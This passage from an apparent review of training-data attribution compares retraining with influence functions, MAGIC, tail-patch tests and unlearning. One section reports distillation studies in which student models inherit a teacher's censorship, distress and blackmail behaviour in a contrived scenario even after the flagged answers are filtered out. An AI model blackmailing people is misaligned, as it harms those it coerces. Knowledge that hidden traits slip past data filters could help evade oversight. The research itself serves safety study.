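The 2024 study compares ablation with retraining on 384 digits and 384 pictures of clothing. Dai and Gifford retrained without each image in turn, keeping the starting weights and batches the same and replacing the removed image with a black one. They counted the outputs for which at least one of the eight most similar training images was also among the eight whose removal changed the output most. In one set of 1,024 outputs, this was true of 272 with ablation and 283 with retraining, compared with 159 expected by chance. The two methods matched visual similarity about equally often, but this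 doesn't show that they would identify the same training images as influential for the same output. Dai and Gifford also retrained only once for each removal, so noise could explain much of the weak agreement.

The extended study provides stronger evidence. It trained 1,282 separate models on small sets of digits, without any ensemble, and still found attribution decay. Ablation alone is therefore unlikely to produce the decay, but the test covers only simple images and small data sets. Kaptur notes that the largest training set in the study has 162,770 images, while commercial models train on around a billion. Commercial models also still produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of roughly one in a million, and the original image may well have a large effect on the copy. It is not known whether attribution decays in the same way in language models.

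### Traits that survive filtering

A related puzzle comes up in distillation, where a student language model trains on answers written by a teacher model. The student can acquire the teacher's bad habits along with its abilities. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) highlights experiments in which deleting the answers that showed a bad habit did not stop the student from acquiring it.

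Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, had teacher models answer 20,000 varied prompts and then fine-tuned students from other model families on the answers. One teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a test on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The student, Llama-3.2-3B, denied about 1% before training. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 answers as sensitive on these subjects. Conmy removed those four, and after training on the rest the student still denied about 35%.

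Another teacher, Gemma 3 27B, often expressed distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong. Conmy had a judge model score negative emotion in the answers from 0 to 10, and removed the 1,011 in which it found any. The student trained on the remaining answers averaged 0.68 in the test. Combining several passes of the judge to remove 1,988 answers lowered the average only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between seeds. Both scores were well above that of a student trained on another teacher's answers.

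A third experiment compared deleting answers with replacing them. It used a contrived scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail. The student did so in 4.7% of trials before training on answers from Gemma 4 31B, and in 25.8% afterwards. Conmy then changed the data for 844 prompts that involved role-play:

| Treatment of the 844 role-play prompts | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Keep the teacher's answers | 25.8% |
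| Delete the prompts and answers | 26.2% |
| Keep the prompts, use another model's answers | 8.7% |

Replacing the answers removes the old ones and adds new ones, so its effect doesn't prove that the originals caused the blackmail. Removing the old answers accounts for a change of +0.4 points, and adding the new ones for −17.5. The new answers came from a model that rarely resorted to blackmail, and they probably taught the student something that counteracted the rest of the data. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports the same pattern with Google's Gemini. For some small sets of prompts, switching to a different teacher removed a trait, while dropping the prompts did not.

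### Redundancy or a filter that missed the signal?

When a trait survives filtering, the deleted answers may have been redundant, meaning that they and the remaining answers each carried the trait strongly enough to pass it on. Or the filter may have missed the signal, removing answers that contributed little and leaving the influential ones in the data. The conclusion that the deleted answers were harmless is wrong only in the first case.

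For censorship, a missed signal seems much more likely. Four answers out of 20,000 could hardly have caused a trait this strong, and Conmy concludes that it came from the teacher's answers on other subjects. Early follow-up work suggests more general political content may be involved. For negative emotion, the filter may have missed mild cases. Of the 977 answers that only the stricter filter removed, 93% never scored above 2 out of 10, and it may have missed even milder ones. Engels and Nanda include this among seven hypotheses for why filters fail.

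Noise may explain the blackmail result more simply than redundancy or a poor filter. If all 20,000 answers contributed equally and their effects added up, deleting 844 of them would undo about 4% of the 21-point rise, or 0.9 points. The rate varied from 21% to 31% between the three seeds used with unfiltered data, so the experiment could not have detected an effect that small.

Training on the deleted answers alone would help separate these explanations. If the 844 role-play answers pass on the trait, they carry the signal and the other data can substitute for them. If they don't, but 844 of the remaining answers do, the filter chose the wrong answers. If neither group is enough but the full set is, each answer may contribute only a little, or the answers may work only in combination. Each version needs several seeds and a control student trained on the same number of answers from another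 teacher.

Rosser and colleagues note that a language model can judge documents well when the behaviour is obvious from them, but that this is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the data set. They therefore developed GradDiff, an unsupervised method for identifying the trait that a data set passes on, and tested it on data sets whose hidden trait was already known.

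## When retraining and an attribution method disagree, which is wrong?

Suppose an attribution method predicts the effects of removing 50 training examples, and its predictions hardly correlate with the effects measured by retraining. The method may be inaccurate, or the retraining may be so noisy that even a perfect method would get a low score. Both results may also be right but measure different things, because "removing an example" can mean training from scratch without it, continuing to train a finished model without it, or slightly lowering its weight in the loss. In a neural network, these can have quite different effects.

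If the retraining results are noisy, retraining with new seeds will give effects that disagree with the first set, and the method's correlation with retraining will rise as the experimenter averages over more runs. If the method is inaccurate, the correlation will stay low even when the retraining results are reproducible, but improving one of the method's approximations should raise it. If the method and retraining measure different things, the method should agree closely with some other well-defined quantity, which should differ from the result of retraining even without noise. More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

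### Are influence functions fragile?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence functions with retraining on networks of increasing size. For a given network and query, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores. Leaving out one of these images at a time, they continued training the finished network for 6% of the original number of steps and measured the change in the query's loss. The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured changes for the query with the highest loss. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, which makes the loss behave more like a convex function.

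| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The small network in the first row has 2,600 parameters and resembles the one for which Koh and Liang reported good agreement. The correlations generally fall as the networks get deeper, and Basu and colleagues conclude that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. They also recommend weight decay, although two of the four networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Each correlation comes from one query and 40 images, so a value of 0.22 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.5. So the overall decline is more convincing than the difference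 between any two neighbouring rows.

For the small network, the correlation was much lower when they removed training images with less extreme influence scores. An inaccurate attribution method could cause this, but so could noisy retraining results, because noise hides small effects more easily than large ones.

An ImageNet experiment gives direct evidence that retraining can be a poor reference. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet50, chose two queries, and continued training for two epochs without each of the 50 highest-scoring images in turn. The correlations between the scores and the measured effects were below 0.15. But when they continued training for two epochs with no images removed, the loss on one query still fell by 0.679. A shift shared by all the runs would not change a correlation, but the measured effects also varied a lot, and Basu and colleagues describe the reference as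 noisy. Some of the attribution method's apparent fragility on ImageNet may therefore come from the retraining.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, more carefully repeated one of these experiments, which uses Iris, a data set of 150 flowers with four measurements each. Basu's group had found that the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when a small network was widened from 8 to 50 units, and also fell with depth. Epifano's group trained each design 50 times from different starting weights and found no significant effect of width or depth.

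This doesn't fully refute the earlier result. Epifano and colleagues computed influence and continued training only for the network's last layer. With the other layers fixed, the last layer is a linear classifier, which normally has a convex loss. Influence functions should therefore work about equally well at any depth. Basu's group describes no such restriction for its Iris networks, which were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. Epifano's group also found that correlations fell sharply as networks grew on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

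They suspect that the validation procedure is at fault. When they continued training a network on MNIST, the query's loss fluctuated, which suggests the network had left the minimum where it started. They also criticise the Spearman correlation, because it was about 0.85 both in a case where the predicted and measured changes matched closely, apart from scale, and in one where the two differed greatly. This example shows that a rank correlation can make a method look better than it is, but it doesn't explain why an accurate method would get a low score.

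### Five steps from retraining to an influence function

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, by Juhan Bae, Nathan Ng and colleagues, tests directly whether the two answer different questions. It starts with retraining from scratch and changes one thing at a time until the result is the usual influence function. This divides the disagreement into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap comes from starting at the trained weights instead of the original random weights. With a strictly convex loss, both lead to the same minimum. A neural network has many minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches.
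2. The proximity gap comes from damping. The Hessian of a network often has no usable inverse, so practitioners add a small number λ to its diagonal. This has the same effect as penalising the new weights for moving away from the trained ones.
3. The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. If training continues without an example, much of the change comes from the longer training rather than from the removal.
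4. The linearisation error comes from extrapolating in a straight line from a tiny change in an example's weight to its complete removal.
5. The solver error arises because the inverse Hessian of a large network is too big to compute exactly, so software approximates its product with a gradient.

Bae, Ng and colleagues reserve the word "error" for the last two, because the first three changes each produce a different question with its own correct answer. After the first three changes, the question is what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the trained weights and let *f*(θ, *x*) be the network's output for input *x*. For the complete removal of an example *z* from *n* examples, the PBRF gives the weights

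$$\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\bigl(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\bigr)\;-\;\frac1n\,L(z;\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training data, the second rewards a higher loss on *z*, and the third penalises changes to the weights. Without the second term, the trained weights would already be the best solution, even if training had stopped early.

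*D* is the Bregman divergence. For a new prediction *y*, an old prediction *y*ˢ and a label *t*, with loss ℓ, it is

$$D(y,y^s)=\ell(y,t)-\ell(y^s,t)-\nabla\ell(y^s,t)^{\top}(y-y^s).$$

This measures how far the loss at the new prediction lies above the loss's tangent at the old prediction. For squared error it simplifies to (*y* − *y*ˢ)², which depends only on the change in the prediction and not on the label.

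For example, suppose a model predicts the same number for every input. Its ten training values have a mean of 5, one of them is 13, and training stops early with the prediction at 4. The 13 pulls the prediction up, because training until the loss stops falling would give 5 with all ten values and 4.11 without the 13. But if we compare the retrained model's 4.11 with the original model's 4, the 13 seems to have held the prediction down, because the original model's training stopped early. The PBRF without damping gets the direction right and gives 3, a fall of 1.0. The influence function predicts a fall of 0.9, and the 0.1 difference is linearisation error.

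### What the five gaps measured

Bae, Ng and colleagues trained each network once, then removed 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time. They measured each part of the disagreement as the average distance between the outputs of two networks on the training data:

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
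| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small language model, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The values in the last two columns are small compared with those in the first three, so for the networks in this table, a better solver alone would do little to bring influence functions closer to retraining from scratch.

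The comparison of test losses supports the same conclusion. The next table gives the Spearman correlation between the influence function's predictions and three references for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
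| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

(Another table in the paper gives 0.91 instead of 0.99 for what appears to be the same two-hidden-layer network.) With 20 removals, unrelated quantities often have a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4, positive or negative, so the middle column is hard to interpret. For most of the networks, the agreement with the PBRF is much too strong to be chance.

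But the comparison doesn't cleanly show whether influence functions disagree with retraining because they measure something different or because the retraining results are noisy. The paper measured each retraining effect once, for random examples whose true effects were probably tiny. The PBRF measures a different quantity from retraining, but it is also much less noisy, because its penalties keep the network close to the trained weights and limit how much small differences can grow. If noise was the main problem, influence functions should agree better with retraining averaged over many seeds. Li and colleagues did find a correlation of about 0.4 after averaging over 50 seeds, so noise probably explains part of the near-zero correlations.

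Another experiment shows that longer training also matters. For each removal, Bae, Ng and colleagues continued training twice from the same weights, once with all the data and once without the example, and used the difference between the two resulting sets of weights as the effect of the removal. This raised the Pearson correlation with influence-function estimates on four data sets from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. Anyone who continues training a finished model instead of retraining should therefore include the full-data control.

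The PBRF has become a common way to interpret influence functions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for language models, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents it as a way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original formula. However, agreement with the PBRF shows mainly that the calculation is accurate, since the usual influence function is a linear approximation to the PBRF. Whether the PBRF is useful depends on the task. Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that it can identify influential or mislabelled examples, which doesn't require an exact prediction of retraining. But a developer who wants to know how the next model would behave without certain data needs that prediction.

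### Which assumptions can be repaired?

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines five assumptions behind influence functions and related methods, and argues that four of them can be repaired.

An influence function can be correct even when the loss isn't convex. If the Hessian has an inverse, slightly changing an example's weight moves a minimum of the loss only slightly, and the influence function correctly predicts where it goes. Retraining from scratch may give a different result simply because it reaches a different minimum. If the Hessian has no inverse, the calculation can leave out directions in which the loss is flat. Damping alone may not be enough, since in one ResNet the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation was around 0.0001.

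The other two repairable assumptions concern the course of training. Influence functions based on the Hessian ignore the path the weights took to their final values. TracIn includes that path, but sums each step's contribution as if a change at one step had no effect on later ones. Schioppa and colleagues derive the missing term, in which each later step multiplies a change in the weights by *I* − η*H*. This is the same factor that makes tiny differences between runs grow or shrink.

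The assumption they can't repair is that the change in the weights stays small enough for a linear approximation. The predicted change can grow at every training step, and in their experiments it grew faster than linearly. Eventually the two runs are too far apart for the approximation to work. This happens even when training is deterministic, so it is an error in the method, not retraining noise. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, but generally not of complete retraining.

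This doesn't contradict the tiny linearisation errors in the five-part comparison, where the PBRF's penalties kept the weights close to their starting point. A full training run has no such restriction.

### Using the wrong optimizer

Some errors are easier to fix. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that follow training step by step. Most of these methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. But developers usually train modern models with AdamW, which also uses gradients from earlier steps and divides each weight's movement by the typical size of its recent gradients.

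An attribution formula derived for SGD can give some weights far too much importance when the model was trained with AdamW. Suppose one weight typically has gradients of about 1 and another of about 0.01. SGD moves the first weight a hundred times as far as the second, while AdamW moves them about equally. The corrected formula tracks AdamW's running averages as well as the weights, because removing an example also changes those averages and, through them, the later steps.

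To test it, Deng and colleagues left an example out of a single training step and kept the rest of the run the same, including all the later batches. This leaves almost no retraining noise, apart from effects such as rounding, which they found to be small. A low correlation with this reference is therefore mostly the method's fault. They tested 200 removals for each MNIST network and 50 for each language model. The table shows some of the Spearman correlations:

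| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The corrected formula did better in every case, often by a wide margin. For GPT-2, the SGD assumption had caused much of the disagreement. But with the highest learning rate on MNIST, the correlation remained below 0.1 after the correction. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the linear approximation. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the removal, as the analysis by Schioppa's group would suggest.

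The best MNIST results also come from networks that barely changed during training. Those runs took about 78 steps, and AdamW moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, so at the lowest rate in the table no weight moved by more than about 0.0008. The GPT-2 results are more encouraging because fine-tuning often uses similar learning rates, but those runs took fewer than 100 steps. GPT-2 also saw each text three times, and the experiment removed it from only one step, so the reference is narrower than ordinary removal.

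### Differentiating through a whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, go further and calculate the derivative through the entire training run without approximating it. They fix the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice, so that the readout depends only on the weight *w*ᵢ that each training example has in the loss. Every *w*ᵢ is 1 in ordinary training, and setting one to 0 removes that example while leaving its place in the batch empty. If *f*(*w*) is the readout on a query, MAGIC predicts

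$$f(w)\;\approx\;f(1,\dots,1)+\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i-1).$$

A model with one parameter θ and two training steps shows how the calculation works. The parameter starts at 0, the loss is the squared distance from a target, and the learning rate is 0.25, so each step moves θ halfway to the target. Example A has a target of 1 and moves θ to 0.5. Example B then has a target of 3 and moves θ to 1.75. The readout is θ itself.

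MAGIC works backwards from the last training step. Step two moved θ by 1.25, so the derivative for B is 1.25. Step two also halved the effect of any earlier change in θ. Step one moved θ by 0.5, so the derivative for A is half of that, or 0.25. The predicted readout is 0.5 without B and 1.5 without A, and retraining gives exactly these values. The predicted readout without either example is 0.25, but the true value is 0, because adding the derivatives ignores the interaction between the two examples, even though each derivative is exact.

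For a real network, the calculation requires the state of training at every step, including AdamW's running averages. Storing every state would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps only a few and recomputes the others as needed. One query takes about three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all the training examples, but each new query requires another pass. A follow-up paper, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), aims to recover the derivatives for many queries at once.

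Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets and retraining with the same random choices. When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's scores fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the effects became less linear.

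The other methods score low partly because their approximations are inaccurate and partly because the test measures something different from what they estimate. If an example's effect varies between seeds, even a method that perfectly predicted the average effect would do badly on a test that uses one particular seed.

MAGIC can predict the effect of removing examples, even though deleting one can send training to a different solution, because Ilyas and Engstrom require training to be smooth. This means that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. If training amplified every small difference, a derivative would be useless for predicting a removal. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures are not smooth and that adapting them can take work. One solution is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting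 point, which fits the finding of Kwok and colleagues that networks are most sensitive at the beginning. But MAGIC then doesn't measure how the data influenced those first steps.

### The average model or the model in hand?

Behind these comparisons is a dispute about what attribution should predict. If the target is the average over seeds, no method can perfectly predict a single retrained model. Ilyas and Engstrom write the expected squared error of a prediction *g* as

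$$\mathbb E\bigl[(g-f)^2\bigr]=\bigl(g-\mathbb E[f]\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

Here *f* is the readout after retraining with a random seed. A better method can reduce the first term, but not the variance. Fixing all the random choices makes the variance zero and a perfect prediction possible.

The best argument for using the average effect across seeds is that we learn little about the data from an effect that changes sign with the seed. The average, one of the targets of the distributional approach, suits decisions about future training runs because nobody knows those runs' random choices in advance. Other researchers can also check the average without the original seed or software.

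The best argument for measuring influence on a single model is that people usually want to explain something a particular model did, such as a deployed classifier's misreading of a scan, and an average over retrained models may not describe that model. A developer who wants to remove an example's influence from an existing model also needs to know how the example affected that model.

Ilyas and Engstrom add that a perfect method for single models would also give the average across seeds, since one could apply it to models trained with many seeds and average the predictions. The results for each seed can't be recovered from the average. This is a good argument in principle, but using MAGIC with 50 seeds would take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs for one query. For a large data set, that is still far less than retraining repeatedly without each example would take.

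The single-model question is itself ambiguous, because "the same run without this example" can mean several things. With the same seed, leaving a gap in the batch can produce a different model from moving the later examples forward, so the two methods can give opposite answers. An explanation of one model is therefore most convincing when such details barely affect the result, which is also when MAGIC works best. When they do affect it, the experimenter should specify exactly how the example was removed, and the average over seeds is safer to report.

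### When a learner collects its own data

Fixing the random choices doesn't settle the question if the learner's actions determine what data it gets later, as in reinforcement learning. Suppose a program can play two slot machines. Machine A pays out 80% of the time and machine B 50%. The program tries each once, losing on A and winning on B. From then on it plays whichever machine has the higher average payout so far, which is always B, because the one loss left A's average at zero.

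If an experimenter deletes the loss on A from the record and refits the program to everything else, its estimate for B doesn't change. But if the program starts again without that loss, it has to try A once more. It will probably win, and may then play A most of the time. The loss had a large effect because it determined which data the program collected afterwards.

Refitting to the stored record shows how an experience affects what the program infers from a fixed set of data. Running the program again shows how the experience affects its whole development, but adds randomness from the environment to the randomness of training. Methods that replay the original batches, including MAGIC and the corrected formula for AdamW, measure the effect with the data held fixed. Deng and colleagues leave open whether the errors they measured follow the same pattern in reinforcement learning. If an attribution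 method gives the loss on A a low score and a new run shows a large effect, both can be right because they measure different effects.

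## What can stand in for retraining when a model is too large?

Nearly all the retraining described so far used models small enough to train many times. Large language models are hard to retrain many times, mainly because of pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its pretraining data contain about 6 trillion tokens in 1.26 billion different documents, so retraining without each document in turn would take 1.26 billion pretraining runs.

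Testing only a sample of documents still takes too much compute. The design that Li and colleagues used for GPT-2 small, with 50 removals and 50 seeds, takes 2,550 runs. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 2.5 × 10²³ for one run of OLMo3-7B. A thousand GPUs, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need about a week for one run and 50 years for all 2,550. Even the 500 runs behind a typical linear datamodeling score (LDS), each on half the data, would take five years. The 2,550 runs would probably also be uninformative, because noise would almost always hide the effect of one document among 1.26 billion.

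Researchers therefore give up some part of the original experiment. (Switching off parts of an ensemble, as Dai and Gifford did, also avoids retraining, but only for models built that way from the start.)

### Retraining a smaller model

One option is to run the whole experiment on a smaller model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether training data affect small and large language models in the same way. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by data-selection methods. They checked whether the training sets that gave the largest model a low test loss did the same for the smaller ones.

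Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest model, had losses that correlated highly with that model's, even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest models used 370 times less compute. Their losses still correlated well with the largest model's on four of the six test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. On individual queries, agreement was high for most of HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and lower for SQuAD.

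If a small model is an adequate proxy and needs 175 times less compute per run, 500 of its runs take about as much compute as three runs of the large model. But Khaddaj and colleagues compared training sets from different sources, which differ far more than one training set with and without a single document. They trained one model of each size on each training set, and the high correlations show that the noise was small compared with these large differences. The correlations are little evidence of how well a small model can stand in for a large one when the change is a single document.

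Their experiment with image classifiers is closer to ordinary attribution. They computed TRAK scores on small networks, then tested how well these scores predicted the losses of a large network retrained on random subsets. On ImageNet, the LDS was 0.21 with scores from the large network and never fell below 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. The small networks' scores were almost as useful as the large network's, but neither predicted retraining well. Khaddaj and colleagues put the low LDS values down to both the attribution methods and the randomness of retraining.

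Proxy size mattered more for choosing training data. When data for the 760-million-parameter model was selected with smaller language models, the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the larger model's, although the selected data still beat random data. The largest language model in the study is about a tenth the size of OLMo3-7B, so using such proxies for today's large models is an extrapolation.

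### Repeating only the last stage

When a model is too large to retrain fully, an experimenter can remove data from a later training stage and repeat only that stage. Developers usually follow pretraining with much shorter stages, such as supervised fine-tuning on example answers and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, repeated the preference training of OLMo 2, which had picked up a harmful behaviour during that stage. For each attribution method, the researchers took the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and either deleted them or swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then retrained from the checkpoint saved just before preference training and compared the result with a model retrained on the unmodified pairs. Deleting the pairs is a true remove-and-retrain experiment for that stage, whereas swapping the answers also teaches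 the model the opposite preference.

The main limitation of retraining only the fine-tuning stage is that the model keeps everything it learned earlier. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, filtered the supervised fine-tuning data of an OLMo model and retrained. Filtering had little effect on most of the behaviours they targeted, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. The remaining fine-tuning examples may have made up for the missing ones. The model may also have learned the behaviours in pretraining, but this experiment can't test that.

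### Further training of the finished model

Someone who downloads a model often has neither the original training program nor any intermediate checkpoints. Dennis Wei and colleagues discuss this situation in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* and propose further training as its gold standard. The experimenter makes two copies of the finished model and trains both a little longer, one on all the data and one without the example *z*. The measured effect is the difference between their losses on the query, averaged over several data orders:

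$$\mathbb E_{\xi}\Bigl[L\bigl(q;\,\theta+\Delta\theta(S\setminus z,\xi)\bigr)-L\bigl(q;\,\theta+\Delta\theta(S,\xi)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here θ is the finished model's weights, Δθ is the change that further training makes to them, and ξ is the random choices in that training, mainly the data order. The second term adjusts for the change that further training causes even with no examples removed.

On some data sets, this adjustment left a bias that varied from epoch to epoch, so in their main experiments Wei and colleagues subtracted the average over all the removal runs instead. These scores show which examples matter more than others, but not whether a typical removal helps or harms the query.

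Wei and colleagues stress that further training measures the finished model's sensitivity to an example, whereas retraining measures what the example contributed during training. Suppose a model learned a company's address from a single document. A model retrained without that document wouldn't know the address, so the document's contribution is large. The finished model would probably still know the address after a few hundred more steps without the document, so its sensitivity is small. It might forget the address with enough further training, so the result depends on how long the experimenter continues, and Wei and colleagues don't settle how long that should be. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the examples that influenced a model most in the past aren't necessarily the ones to train it on next.

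Researchers used further training to judge eight gradient-based attribution methods on four tabular data sets, CIFAR-10 and a sentiment test for BERT. They removed 50 or 100 training examples one at a time and used 100 data orders for each example. Methods that compare gradients sometimes agreed well with further training at first, but the agreement faded as training continued. Influence functions were more stable, but their agreement never got as high. Agreement was much lower for images and text than for tables.

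These results show how well the methods predict sensitivity, but they don't test whether sensitivity predicts the outcome of retraining from scratch. The large warm-start gap that Bae, Ng and colleagues measured suggests it often doesn't. Further training makes most sense for questions about a specific trained model, since every run starts from that model's weights.

It also takes a lot of computing. Averaging over more data orders brought the measured effects closer to the methods' predictions, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orders. With 20 data orders, testing 50 examples takes 1,000 removal runs and 20 full-data runs. If each run is a thousandth as long as pretraining, the whole experiment takes about as much computing as pretraining the model again.

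### One step on the highest-ranked examples

The tail-patch test takes one more gradient step on chosen training examples, starting from the finished model, instead of removing them and retraining. An attribution method picks the examples with the highest scores for a query, and the experimenter measures how much the step raises the probability of the query's text. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced the test in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, where they traced the predictions of a language model with 8 billion parameters.

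Chang and colleagues took a separate step for each example and averaged the results. Li and colleagues took one step per query on a batch of all the top-ranked examples, with 8 examples for OLMo3-7B and 48 for Apertus-70B. Testing 1,000 queries this way takes 1,000 steps and no retraining.

A short calculation shows what the test rewards. If the step is small and uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a batch of *k* examples lowers the query's loss by about

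$$\frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla L(q)^{\top}\nabla L(z_i).$$

Examples score highly if their gradients are large and point in the same direction as the query's. If the model has memorised an example, that example's gradient is close to zero, so another training step on it changes almost nothing. But the model might have done much worse on the query if it had never seen the example.

Li and colleagues therefore compared the test with the LDS on GPT-2 small, where retraining was feasible. When they plotted the two scores against each other for many attribution methods and settings, the points lay close to a straight line. The clearest exception was representation similarity, which ranks examples by how closely the model's internal activations for them resemble those for the query. Li and colleagues suspect that this method does not find the examples that would change the weights most in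 a single step.

They then used the tail-patch test to compare methods on the two larger models. The table shows the best setting for each method:

| Method | LDS, GPT-2 small | Tail-patch score, OLMo3-7B | Tail-patch score, Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 0.99% | 0.39% |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 0.55% | 0.18% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.41% | – |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.14% | – |

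The agreement on GPT-2 small supports only a narrow use of the test on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, which is comparing similar methods on the same model. LoRIF and LoGRA are closely related, and the gap between their scores on OLMo3-7B is far larger than the reported margins of error of 0.07 and 0.04 points.

The evidence for anything broader is weak. Many of the points on the GPT-2 plot are the same few methods with more or less compression, so the line partly shows that heavy compression hurts both scores. The one method that doesn't use gradients fits the line worst, so the test could score other such methods too low. It may also score some gradient methods too high. The plain gradient dot product has less than a fifth of LoGRA's LDS on GPT-2 small, but three quarters of LoGRA's tail-patch score on OLMo3-7B. The change of model could explain this, but so could the formula above,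 in which large dot products directly raise the score.

Li and colleagues changed the task with the size of the model. They attributed GPT-2 small's predictions to all the data they trained it on, but for the larger models, they attributed the models' own answers to the fine-tuning data and ignored pretraining. They also tuned the learning rate and batch size by hand for each large model, so scores of 0.99% on one and 0.39% on the other aren't comparable.

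It may be feasible to check the 7-billion-parameter model directly by repeating its fine-tuning on random halves of the data. Computing gradients for its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, each cut to 1,024 tokens, took about 68 hours on one GPU, so a training pass over half of them should take roughly 34. With the noise correction of Vary and colleagues, 32 random halves with two seeds each might be enough, for a total of about 2,200 GPU-hours. Full-length examples and several passes would multiply this figure, but it would still be far less than pretraining the model again would take.

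### Making the model forget

Unlearning also starts from the finished model, but tries to undo the effect of chosen data by training the model to do worse on those data while keeping its performance on the rest. Matlin and colleagues used it to check a map of which parts of OLMo3-7B's pretraining data support which abilities.

They considered the attribution scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they sorted the documents into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They scored up to 10,000 documents per bin, about 5.7 million in total, and averaged the scores in each bin. Averaging reduces independent errors, but not errors shared across a bin.

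The resulting map looked very different for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, than for three tests of science and social-science questions. SocialIQA's bin scores correlated with those of the other tests at 0.06 to 0.22, while the scores for the other three correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. Customer-support texts about literature had the highest score of any bin for SocialIQA but a negative score for each of the other tests.

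To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues made the model forget the highest-scoring documents within each topic, and compared the damage with that from forgetting random documents on the same topic. They used three seeds for each of the 24 topics, which gives 72 pairs. The random control matters because unlearning can damage a model generally, whatever it is supposed to forget. Matlin and colleagues report the median extra loss of accuracy from forgetting the high-scoring documents:

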